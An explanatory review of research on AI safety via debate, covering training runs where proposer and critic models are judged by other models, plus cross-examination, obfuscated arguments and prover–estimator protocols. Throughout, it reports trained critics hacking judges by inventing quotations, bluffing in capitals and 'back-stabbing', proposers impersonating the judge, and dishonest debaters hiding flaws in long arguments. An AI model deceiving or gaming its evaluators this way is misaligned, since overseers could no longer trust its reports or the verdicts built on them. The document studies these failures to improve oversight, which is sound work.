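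The reward encourages the critic to quibble with correct answers. The critic earns nothing if all eight votes accept a correct answer, but 0.125 if a quibble changes just one vote. Averaging the votes gives the algorithm a smoother signal to learn from, but it also lets a misleading critique earn a reward without changing the majority verdict.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem unaided. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped keep the MCC stable and the proposer accurate, and letting the proposer rebut the critique helped more. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the normal judge and a critic but no rebuttal.

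The critic had learned to bluff the weaker judge. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold type and capitals. The proposer could answer in a rebuttal, though it too learned to write in capitals and to accuse the critic. Even so, the judge's short responses dealt more with the mathematics when there was a rebuttal.

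Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no advantage from a rebuttal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly reports that, in tests on untrained models, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge. These results are compatible if rebuttals mainly help by correcting false accusations. An untrained critic probably makes fewer of these than one trained to win, and a capable judge can dismiss some without a rebuttal.

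The judge with the rebuttal had a lower MCC than the normal judge with only a critic, but its MCC fell at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more for accuracy than the starting MCC. This is plausible because even an inaccurate judge can improve the proposer as long as correct answers still get more reward on average.

### Proposers and critics told to mislead

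The same reward that overrode the Honest Broker prompt also overrode prompts to be dishonest. In these runs, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to solve each problem, hide a subtle mistake in its solution, and make sure the final answer was wrong. In some runs with the weaker judge, they also told the critic to defend wrong answers and invent flaws in correct ones.

The proposer at first followed the instruction to give wrong answers, though sometimes clumsily. One early solution includes the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". The proposer's accuracy started far lower than in the ordinary runs but rose to a similar peak, and by late training its solutions were indistinguishable from those of a proposer with the normal prompt. Evidently, it was easier to convince the judge by solving a problem properly than by constructing a false solution that would survive inspection.

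This recovery is weak evidence for the critic in particular because it also happened without one. Again, the critic kept accuracy from falling afterwards. With the weaker judge and no critic, the proposer seemed to spend about the first 20% of training learning to ignore its prompt before it began to hack.

The critic instructed to mislead never stopped inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept accepting its claims, so the verdicts were less accurate than in ordinary debates. The proposer's accuracy still peaked at about the same level, so dishonest criticism can evidently leave the proposer's answers largely unharmed.

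Kenton and colleagues describe this as a mild test. Training can easily override an instruction in a prompt, but a model that had acquired a deceptive goal in earlier training might keep that goal. Debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win. The critic was in effect prompted to lose whenever the answer was wrong, but obeying would have reduced its reward.

### Alternatives that did worse

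Some simpler changes to the training did not help. Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred, hoping that a correct solution would expose a false one. The proposer hacked this judge faster than one that saw a single solution. El and Zou's sales pitches competed in the same way, with nobody responsible for finding errors. Such comparisons efficiently train the model to be preferred, and the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

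Kenton and colleagues also asked the proposer to divide its solution into short numbered steps, so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in the ordinary runs without a critic. They think the effort of keeping to the format made the proposer's mathematics worse.

Two variations on the debate did no better than training with no critic. One let the judge declare a draw, and the other used an existing model as the critic without training it. Kenton and colleagues conclude from the untrained critic's failure that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

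That conclusion may still fit with the clear evidence that untrained critics can help a judge, because that evidence comes from tests in which the proposer was not learning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that, in the three pairs of models where a critic helped, it cut the share of wrong answers accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the share of correct answers rejected. A proposer in training gets thousands of chances to discover which mistakes a fixed critic overlooks, and can then use them to get wrong answers past both the critic and the judge. A critic that is also learning can start to look for those mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but the runs with untrained critics were preliminary, and Kenton and colleagues give few details of them.

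### Limiting the critic's words

The result depends on keeping the critiques short. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues now regard judge hacking as the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players.

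A critic that wins nearly every time damages the proposer's training as well as the judge's verdicts. Reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward between attempts, so if correct and incorrect answers both earn close to zero, the proposer has almost nothing to learn from. A critic can do damage without dominating completely, and its dominance doesn't always stop the proposer from improving. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found that their proposer kept improving while the critic learned spurious attacks that fooled a model judge.

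The critic has an advantage because it goes second. It reads the finished solution and chooses its attack, while the proposer has to write something that will withstand any attack. Kenton and colleagues partly welcome this, since it forces the proposer to be very convincing from the start. They are less happy that, even under the limits, the critic used bold type, capitals and demands that the judge reject the answer because of some catastrophic flaw.

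The judge already had instructions to ignore persuasive language and a warning that the critic would look for flaws in correct solutions. With a 150-word limit, the critic still occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues report no results for higher limits, only for no limit at all, so it is unclear how high the limit could have been before training failed.

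A word limit guards against one known weakness in the judge, but it also makes it harder for an honest critic to expose complicated errors. A few sentences were enough to explain the mistaken bound in the minimum-value problem, but they may not be enough for a subtle error in a long proof. A critic reviewing a research plan or thousands of lines of code would need far more than 150 words to explain what was wrong and why it mattered. If the critic can't explain an error, the judge may accept the answer, and training then rewards the proposer for errors of that kind.

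Developers also need a way to choose the setting. On mathematics problems, they can use the answer key to tell when a setting has failed. Without a key, they could still notice a critic that wins almost every debate, but they might mistake one that unfairly wins a tenth of debates for a good critic.

### Teaching the critic to persuade the judge of the truth

The critic's performance levelled off early, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether it lacked the ability to find errors. They trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. It learned to tell whether a solution was right reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

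The critic therefore seems to have trouble persuading the judge. The judge may not respond enough to the critic's arguments, or its votes may vary too much for the critic to learn what persuades it. Persuading the judge of the truth is also harder than the critic's task in an ordinary debate, because the critic has to support correct answers as well as attack wrong ones, and can't simply repeat whichever attack works best. These difficulties may limit how much a better critic can improve debate, since recognising an error is of little use if the judge doesn't believe the explanation.

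The rules required the judge to decide whether the final answer was correct, but a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. Even after the critic had shown that a step was wrong, the judge might have to solve the problem itself, which is the work that debate is meant to spare it.

A model from the same family as the players, rather than a person, judged all of these debates, and its weaknesses may differ from those of people. Human evaluators might be less impressed by capital letters or by claims of success within a solution, but they tire and may not read 3,000 words of algebra as carefully as a model can. Kenton and colleagues argue that model judges are the realistic case, because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, far too many for people to judge quickly. In their view, people would write the rules of the debate and audit its results.

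Auditing will be harder on the tasks where debate is most needed, such as open-ended research or questions of taste, because they have no answer key. Persuasive or flattering arguments may also be harder to tell from sound ones on these tasks than in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues propose testing debate on such tasks with small models as the debaters and the judge, and using a much stronger model, kept out of training, in place of the answer key.

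## Critics that mislead the judge, and changes to the rounds of debate

Kenton and colleagues used a word limit to stop their critic from winning almost every debate. In a smaller experiment run at about the same time, Wells and colleagues saw a critic learn to mislead the judge while the proposer kept improving. They blame the rules of the debate and suggest two ways to change them.

### A better proposer and a worse judge

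Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model, to play both proposer and critic. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. A second set of runs used a stronger judge, an untrained copy of the debaters' own model. Neither judge changed during training.

In the two-turn debate, the proposer offered a solution and the critic attacked it. The four-turn version added a rebuttal from the proposer and a closing response from the critic. For comparison, Wells and colleagues also trained the proposer in a consultancy and with a reward based on the true answers.

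The proposer's accuracy on held-out questions rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate ended with accuracy between that of consultancy and that of training on true answers, as Wells and colleagues had hoped. With the stronger judge, the four methods did about equally well, probably because that judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly when training began.

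The judge's verdicts, by contrast, became less accurate. In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, they matched the truth much less often after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The stronger judge changed in the same way, but more slowly.

Transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by repeating that it fell short of a complete proof. In the four-turn debates, the critic also learned what Wells and colleagues call a back-stab. It first said that the solution appeared correct, waited for the proposer's rebuttal, and then declared in its last turn that "the proposal is INCORRECT".

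A proposer can still learn when the judge rejects most of its correct answers, because the training algorithm compares attempts at the same question. Wells and colleagues sampled eight debates per question and compared each reward with the average of the eight. Suppose half the solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. A correct solution then scores 25 points above the average. If the critic's bluffing cuts those rates to 20% and 5%, the margin falls to 7.5 points, so training still favours correct answers, but less strongly.

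These results come from a single random seed. Wells and colleagues also put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, which may have favored debate. They did not test a frozen critic, so they can't say how much of the proposer's improvement depended on training the critic.

Kenton and colleagues think the questions were too easy, since the debaters had nearly mastered MATH before training. They suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues capped each output at 768 tokens, which held the debaters back. Easy questions could also encourage bluffing. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic can win more than 10% of its debates only by misleading the judge. Harder questions give an honest critic more real errors to point out, but they don't remove the incentive to mislead, since the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment also learned to quibble with correct solutions.

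### Rewarding rejection and speaking last

Wells and colleagues name two causes of the critic's misleading behaviour. The critic earns reward whenever the judge rejects the solution, whether or not its objections are honest. It also speaks last in both versions of the debate, so the proposer can never answer its final objections. Because the same habits appeared with both judges, Wells and colleagues expect them with other models and tasks too.

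Even a critic with no training in persuasion can badly mislead the judge when it is wrong. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a companion to their paper on weak judges, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let an untrained critic decide whether to agree with the proposer. With their stronger pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that gap arises because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which are also harder for the judge.

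The evidence on speaking last is less consistent. *When Order Matters* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which models read one another's opinions in varying orders, and later opinions had more influence. But the paper itself studies a bias towards the first speaker, in discussions where models take turns and respond to what came before. The advantage of speaking last may therefore depend less on being heard last than on nobody being able to reply.

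It is also unclear whether people would favour the last speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about four detective stories. The side that spoke first accused the real culprit in two stories and an innocent suspect in the other two, and the speaking order within each story never changed. With only four stories, it is hard to separate an effect of speaking order from differences between the stories.

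### Penalising unfounded objections

As one repair, Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. How large the penalty needs to be depends on how often the proposer succeeds. Suppose that a win is worth 1 to the critic, that a bluff adds 50 percentage points to the chance that the judge rejects a correct answer, and that the proposer exposes one bluff in five. Bluffing then lowers the critic's expected score only if the penalty is above 2.5.

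A penalty that large also discourages honest critics. If one sound objection in ten is mistakenly ruled spurious, an honest critic loses an average of 0.25 for each sound objection it raises, so it will do better to ignore any flaw that would reduce the chance of acceptance by less than 25 percentage points. The penalty also gives the proposer a new reason to call every objection spurious, including the correct ones.

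A judge that the critic has learned to fool can't reliably identify unfounded objections. *RLAC* (2025) avoids this problem by using an outside check. The proposer writes a short biography or a computer program, and the critic names one fact it expects to be wrong or one test case it expects the program to fail. A validator then looks up the fact in Wikipedia or runs the test. The critic earns 1 if the failure is real and 0 if it isn't, so even a persuasive objection earns nothing if it is unfounded.

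In this game, training raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B from 65% to 89%. The improvement depended on the validator's rulings. When random labels replaced them in a run with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the share ended at 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. A penalty decided by an easily misled judge would fall at some unknown point between the validator's rulings and random labels.

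Of the methods used in training so far, the one in *RLAC* is the most similar to the proposed penalty, but it relies on a source of truth that is unavailable in the tasks debate was invented for. No published training run appears to have tested the penalty itself, with the proposer exposing bluffs to a fallible judge.

Elasky and colleagues suggest another change to the reward, in which the debaters would compete for it only when they disagree. If they agree, neither gains anything, and both lose if they are wrong. A critic facing a correct answer could then concede without risking a loss. But if a win and a loss were equally large, bluffing would still earn more on average than conceding whenever it worked more than half the time. The critic trained against the Llama judge might well have succeeded that often. The rule also requires someone to know when both debaters are wrong. Elasky and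 colleagues plan to train models with this reward but have not yet reported results.

### Changing who speaks last

The other fix is to have both debaters write their closing statements at the same time, so that neither can tailor its statement to the other's. This would remove the critic's advantage of seeing the rebuttal before making its final attack.

It would not necessarily stop the back-stab, because a critic could still agree at first and save its real objection for the closing statement, when the proposer could not reply. The rules would also have to forbid new objections at that stage, and someone would have to enforce this in training. Liu and colleagues had a similar rule in their detective debates, where rebuttals could reinterpret evidence but not introduce new evidence.

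The judge also has to read the two statements in some order. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues had both debaters write their rebuttals simultaneously, but always placed the critic's after the proposer's in the transcript. The judge reached the same verdict with and without these rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. The debaters were untrained, though, and the paper points out that speeches with no effect on verdicts might still be useful in training. A critic that has learned to back-stab would also give the proposer much more to rebut.

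No published training run appears to compare simultaneous closing statements with sequential ones. The closest test is Kenton and colleagues' experiment, in which a rebuttal gave the proposer the last word and helped only when the judge was weak.

Wells and colleagues are unsure whether such repairs will produce a reliable method. Each repair might expose a subtler way to cheat, in a game of "whack-a-mole".

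### Searching a tree instead of training

Testing every possible fix by training models would be expensive, so Arcadia Alignment uses best-of-N selection instead. A model writes many solutions to a question and many critiques of each solution, and a judge model scores every pair. Selecting the solutions and critiques that score well for their side imitates what training would reward, without changing any model.

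The example below uses invented scores for two solutions with two critiques each. Each score is the judge's estimate of the chance that the solution is correct.

| | No critique | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average of the two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Wrong solution | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

An unoptimised critic picks one of its critiques at random, so each solution is worth its average score. An optimised critic draws several critiques and keeps the one that lowers the score most. With two draws, it uses the more damaging critique three-quarters of the time, because it misses that critique only if it draws the other one twice. The correct solution is then worth 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.575, and the wrong one is worth 0.30.

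The proposer then draws solutions in the same way and keeps the one with the highest value. With two draws and no critic, it chooses the wrong solution 75% of the time, because that solution looks better to the judge. With either critic, it chooses the correct solution 75% of the time. Optimising the critic lowers the wrong solution's value from 0.45 to 0.30, but the correct solution already ranked first, so the proposer's accuracy doesn't change.

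The results depend on the scores. If critique 2 cut the wrong solution's score only to 0.50, the wrong solution would have the higher average, 0.625 against 0.60, while a critic that always used its most damaging critique would make the correct solution look better. But if critique 2 were a convincing lie that cut the correct solution's score to 0.10, both critics would make the wrong solution look better.

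Arcadia Alignment built its trees from 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques per solution and 20 rebuttals per critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its private reasoning turned off, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which answered only "yes" or "no". The 28 questions covered programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Most were questions that Sonnet usually got wrong.

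### What the critic and the rebuttal added

Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone led to judge hacking on the programming problems. The judge approved more of the selected solutions, but fewer of them were correct. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so even a weak judge can help select solutions on some tasks.

Adding a critic reduced the hacking on programming and Lean. The judge approved fewer solutions, and more of those selected were correct. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and ARC-AGI but lowered it on Lean, where the judge also approved more solutions. Perhaps a fluent defence made faulty proofs look sound to a judge that could not run the proof checker. On Lean, extra thinking also helped the proposer more than using the same number of tokens for debate.

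Optimising the critic made no measurable difference to average accuracy on any of the three tasks. The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, because it used few questions and the estimates became noisier as selection concentrated on a handful of critiques. On five of the ten programming problems, a more heavily selected critic helped, usually by finding an input that made the program fail. On another problem, even the best critics could not find such an input, and optimising them lowered accuracy.

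In one published example, a successful critique contained an error of its own. The program had to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. In the simplest case that reveals the program's mistake, a centre is connected to two endpoints, and the walk starts at the centre. The first step reaches one endpoint, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other endpoint takes three more steps on average, for a total of five. The program's formula gives six. A weak critique also calculated six and left the judge's approval at 59%. The strong critique calculated four, rejected the formula, and reduced approval to zero. The judge was right to reject the program but evidently didn't notice the critic's arithmetic error.

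### Why a frozen critic failed in training

Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that an untrained critic is enough, but in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs, a frozen critic worked no better than no critic.

The most likely explanation is that best-of-N selects less strongly than training does. It can only choose among solutions the model already writes. If a trick appears in one solution in a thousand, a sample of 50 has only about a 5% chance of containing it. Training can make the trick common and spread it to other questions. This happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, where the proposer learned to impersonate the judge.

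*RLAC* supports this explanation. Over three rounds of training on programming, the share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while a trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The proposer learned to avoid the errors that the frozen critic looked for. In the biographies, it learned to state fewer facts, which gave the critic less to challenge. Training with a frozen critic still raised the proposer's score on the programming benchmark from 91.5% to 92.1%, compared with 93.3% for a trained critic.

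Averaging probably matters too. In Arcadia Alignment's trees, a solution's value with an unoptimised critic depends on many critiques, whereas in Kenton and colleagues' debates each solution normally received one. A follow-up analysis of the trees found that averaging over more critiques had a large effect on accuracy, while picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming with rebuttals. Arcadia Alignment's prompts forbade critics from conceding, so every correct solution received some bad objections. Averaging reduces the effect of any one bad objection that happens to convince the judge, as long as attacks on wrong solutions are more convincing overall.

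The choice of models may explain part of the difference. Sonnet 4.6 is much stronger than the judges that assessed its arguments, and Kenton and colleagues don't say which model served as their frozen critic. Differences between the tasks are a less convincing explanation, because in *RLAC* a frozen critic became less effective on programming, where Arcadia Alignment had found an unoptimised critic sufficient. A fairer comparison would train a proposer on those programming problems against a frozen critic and average several critiques of each solution.

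### Whether the critic has to be honest

Kenton and colleagues would release only the proposer's answers, so they accept a critic that lies. In Wells and colleagues' runs, the proposer's answers improved even as the critiques became more misleading. A rule that made the critic more cautious could also let more of the proposer's errors through.

This defence is weaker when one model plays both roles, as in both training experiments. Kenton and colleagues argue for debate on the grounds that bad behaviour rewarded in training can generalise. For instance, a coding model rewarded for tampering with its tests might learn that the end justifies the means. Rewarding a critic for inventing quotations could have the same effect on the shared model. Neither experiment tested whether the released model became less honest in other work. Using separate models for the two roles would reduce the risk but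 double the memory needed for training.

A dishonest critic can also distort what the proposer learns. If some correct answers are easier to attack than others, perhaps because they use an unfamiliar method, the proposer may learn to avoid them, and developers without an answer key might not notice.

The critic's honesty matters most if developers keep using debates after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest sometimes running the full debate on a released model's work to catch bad behaviour. A critic trained like the one in Wells and colleagues' four-turn runs would be a poor choice for this, because it would condemn good work along with bad.

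## Breaking arguments into checkable parts: cross-examination and prover–estimator debate

In the experiments described so far, the judge read a whole solution and an attack on it, and debaters trained against that judge learned to sway it with bluffs, bold type and false accusations. Another approach narrows the judge's task by having the debaters keep splitting a disputed claim until they reach a statement simple enough for the judge to check, as in the earlier example of counting primes. Research on this approach mostly consists of mathematical proofs about idealised debaters and debates between people, so there is little evidence of how it affects models in training.

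### Debaters who change what they meant

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they organised at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people as both debaters and judges. The debates were about physics questions that the debaters understood well and the judges did not. A typical question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other argued for a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

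Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced fixed rounds. In each round, both debaters supported their positions with a few short claims and objected to each other's claims. The next round dealt with a single disputed objection, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

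The dishonest debater then began to exploit ambiguity. Debaters could not define every term in the 250 characters allowed per argument, so a debater could wait to see which part of an argument came under attack and choose the meaning that protected it. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The honest debater had trouble explaining this switch in meaning to the judge in a few words.

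Cross-examination is meant to prevent the switch. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent that has seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the honest debater will attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If the copy says that "displacement" covers only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy says it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes instead of sinking. The honest debater can also ask the same question several times and show the judge any contradiction between the answers.

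A smaller example shows why the timing matters. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are actually four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong. The debater loses either way if it has to choose a definition before knowing which part of the argument will be attacked.

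A developer can copy a language model's earlier state by removing the later messages from its input. Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues relied on their good faith instead. When an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters went back to the original statement, agreed on what it meant, and replayed the debate from there. The researchers also designed, but had not tried, a version for teams of two in which a partner who had missed the later rounds would answer the question.

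The evidence that cross-examination works is informal. Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several practical examples. They also proved that it extends the range of problems that ideal debaters can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. But they worried that training on it might be unstable, because a liar's copies have to give the same answers while remaining unpredictable to the opponent, which may be another copy of the same model. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium.

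### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes found another problem when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, it squirts equally far from both, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that it squirts farther from one pipe. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where the error was.

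In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano describe obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest debater splits a false conclusion into many steps, at least one of which is false, but neither debater can tell which. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the steps may be clear and the dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is either.

They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far beyond ordinary computing power. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. Splitting each range again makes the false claim even harder to find.

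To defend any false claim *F*, a debater can pick a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and assert both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the second assertion is false because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first assertion is false, and the second counts as true because its premise is false. Exactly one of the two is therefore false, and the debater doesn't need to know which. The debater can then split each assertion again in the same way. After seven rounds there are 128 statements, one of them false, and an opponent who has to guess at every split reaches it on average once in 128 debates.

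The judge can't reject every long argument whose opponent claims it has a flaw but can't locate it, because a dishonest critic can make the same complaint about a sound argument. Either way, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater calls sound and the other says must contain a mistake somewhere. Checking a single step rarely helps the judge tell the two cases apart, because almost every step of a dishonest argument is correct too. Honest arguments about the physics questions were also long. Two of them had around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident of the final claims to side with the honest debater.

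Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They had no solution to the problem. If it is general, it limits every method in which a critic has to point out the error. A judge can then trust an argument only if it is short enough that random checking would find a mistake, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes.

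### Writing out every step

One response is to require the proposer to write down every step of its computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes a debate in which the critic then gives the location of a wrong step and the judge checks only that step. An honest critic can find the mistake by repeating the computation and comparing the results. This takes time proportional to about *T* log *T*, where *T* is the time needed to solve the problem without a debate. Arguing honestly therefore takes little more time than working out the answer, and the honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The original debate proposal lacked this guarantee because it assumed that both sides had unlimited computing power.

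People often disagree about whether a step is correct, so a second version of the protocol treats human judgement as a probability. In the paper's example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one for a clear methodological flaw. The model must predict what share of people would see that flaw, such as three quarters. If the critic objects, human raters examine the study, and the model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to its prediction.

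This version works well only if small errors in the predicted judgements can't add up to a different conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number *K* to limit how far an error can shift the final result. *K* is small when the result is an average of many people's answers, since one mistaken prediction hardly changes it, but large when the result depends on whether an odd number of people answered yes, since a single mistake reverses it. The number of human judgements needed grows with *K*² but not with the length of the task.

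The number of human judgements can be very large even if it doesn't grow. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* equal to 1, settling one objection would take about 20 million. A tighter proof might need far fewer, but the current one only shows how the required work grows and doesn't estimate how much training would need in practice.

The guarantee also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that the proposer can write out the entire argument in steps that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why the second assumption is severely restrictive. A computation that is short for a model, which can use concepts people don't have, may be too long for the model ever to write out in steps people could check. Splitting the argument and following only one branch would avoid writing out the rest, but it would bring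 back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

### How little the judge needs to read

If the critic can always find the mistake, the judge has very little work to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of a correct verdict when the honest side plays well.

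They picture a calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates, each with two inputs and one output. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic gives the address of one that is wrong. The judge reads the address, the gate's output and its two inputs, which takes at most

log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits.

That is 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. When the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least about 20 bits, and harder problems can need somewhat more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give about 20 bits for an input of that length however complex the problem is, which is too low for some problems. Their main theorem is that the problems debate can settle efficiently at all are exactly those a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Letting the judge choose at random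 what to read would barely reduce the number of bits needed.

These results are about ideal debaters and have not been tested in experiments on models or people. A bit also differs from a human judgement, since a person usually needs context to understand one line of a long argument. More importantly for deception, the critic in this theory has unlimited computing power, so it always finds the faulty gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

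### Replacing the critic with an estimator

An honest critic facing an obfuscated argument can judge that the conclusion is probably false, but the rules give it no way to report this without naming a specific step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first posted as a preprint in June 2025) changes the rules so that it can express doubt. The prover, like the proposer, gives an answer and splits it into subclaims. The estimator replaces the critic and only assigns probabilities. The prover, rather than its opponent, then chooses which subclaim to examine.

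A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives its probability that the true answer is yes, and the prover gets a small initial reward that is larger, on average, the more the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover bets on whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
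4. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Together, these imply a new probability for the claim itself.
5. If the prover bet in the right direction, it gains on average the difference between the old and new probabilities, multiplied by the stake for that round. If it bet in the wrong direction, it loses that amount. The estimator's reward is always the opposite of the prover's.
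6. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with a higher stake. In the last round there is no further splitting, and a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probability.

Suppose the prover claims that a bridge design is safe, and the estimator gives this a probability of 0.3. The prover bets that 0.3 is too low and splits the claim into subclaims about loads, materials and foundations. If the estimator's probabilities for these imply that the design is safe with probability 0.6, its estimates are inconsistent, and the prover gains 0.3 times the stake. To avoid such losses, the estimator has to keep its probabilities consistent from one round to the next, and consistent with human judgment in the last round.

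The last round also borrows from cross-examination. The prover has to supply evidence for the final subclaim without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't invent evidence to suit the branch the debate followed.

### One false claim among a hundred

Suppose a dishonest prover supports a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. A critic who had to name the false one would guess correctly in one debate out of 100, and the prover would win the other 99.

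An estimator can instead state what it knows, which is that one subclaim is false and each is equally likely to be the one. This gives every subclaim a probability of 0.99 and the conclusion a probability of zero. The prover must now choose a subclaim and bet on the direction of the estimator's error. In a debate with one round of splitting, the final stake is 1, and betting that 0.99 is too low has these results:

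| Subclaim the prover chooses | Chance | Prover's gain |
|---|---|---|
| True | 99% | +0.01 |
| False | 1% | −0.99 |

The average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. Betting that 0.99 is too high swaps the gains and losses, so it also averages zero. The prover gains nothing on average from the lie, even though the estimator never locates the flaw.

The estimator has to report how the subclaims are related and how likely each one is. If it gave each of 100 subclaims a probability of 0.99 and treated them as independent, its probability for the conclusion would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which still leaves substantial doubt. But an estimator that had first given the conclusion a probability of zero would have contradicted itself, and the prover could collect 0.37 times that round's stake. Barnes and Christiano had noticed the same difficulty with individually believable claims in their own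 debates, where an honest debater might not know which of two claims was false but be sure that they weren't both true.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues generalize this case to *q* subclaims. The estimator gives each a 1/*q* chance of being false, so when the prover picks a true one, as it nearly always will, the estimator is wrong by only 1/*q*. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to at most 1/*q*², or one in ten thousand for the 100 subclaims here.

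### Why some honest arguments lose

An honest prover might also need 100 subclaims, all of them true. If the estimator wrongly assumes that one is false and gives each a probability of 0.99, the prover can bet that 0.99 is too low and gain 0.01 every time. This is the only difference between the honest argument and the obfuscated one, and the rules have to use it to reward the prover for telling the truth.

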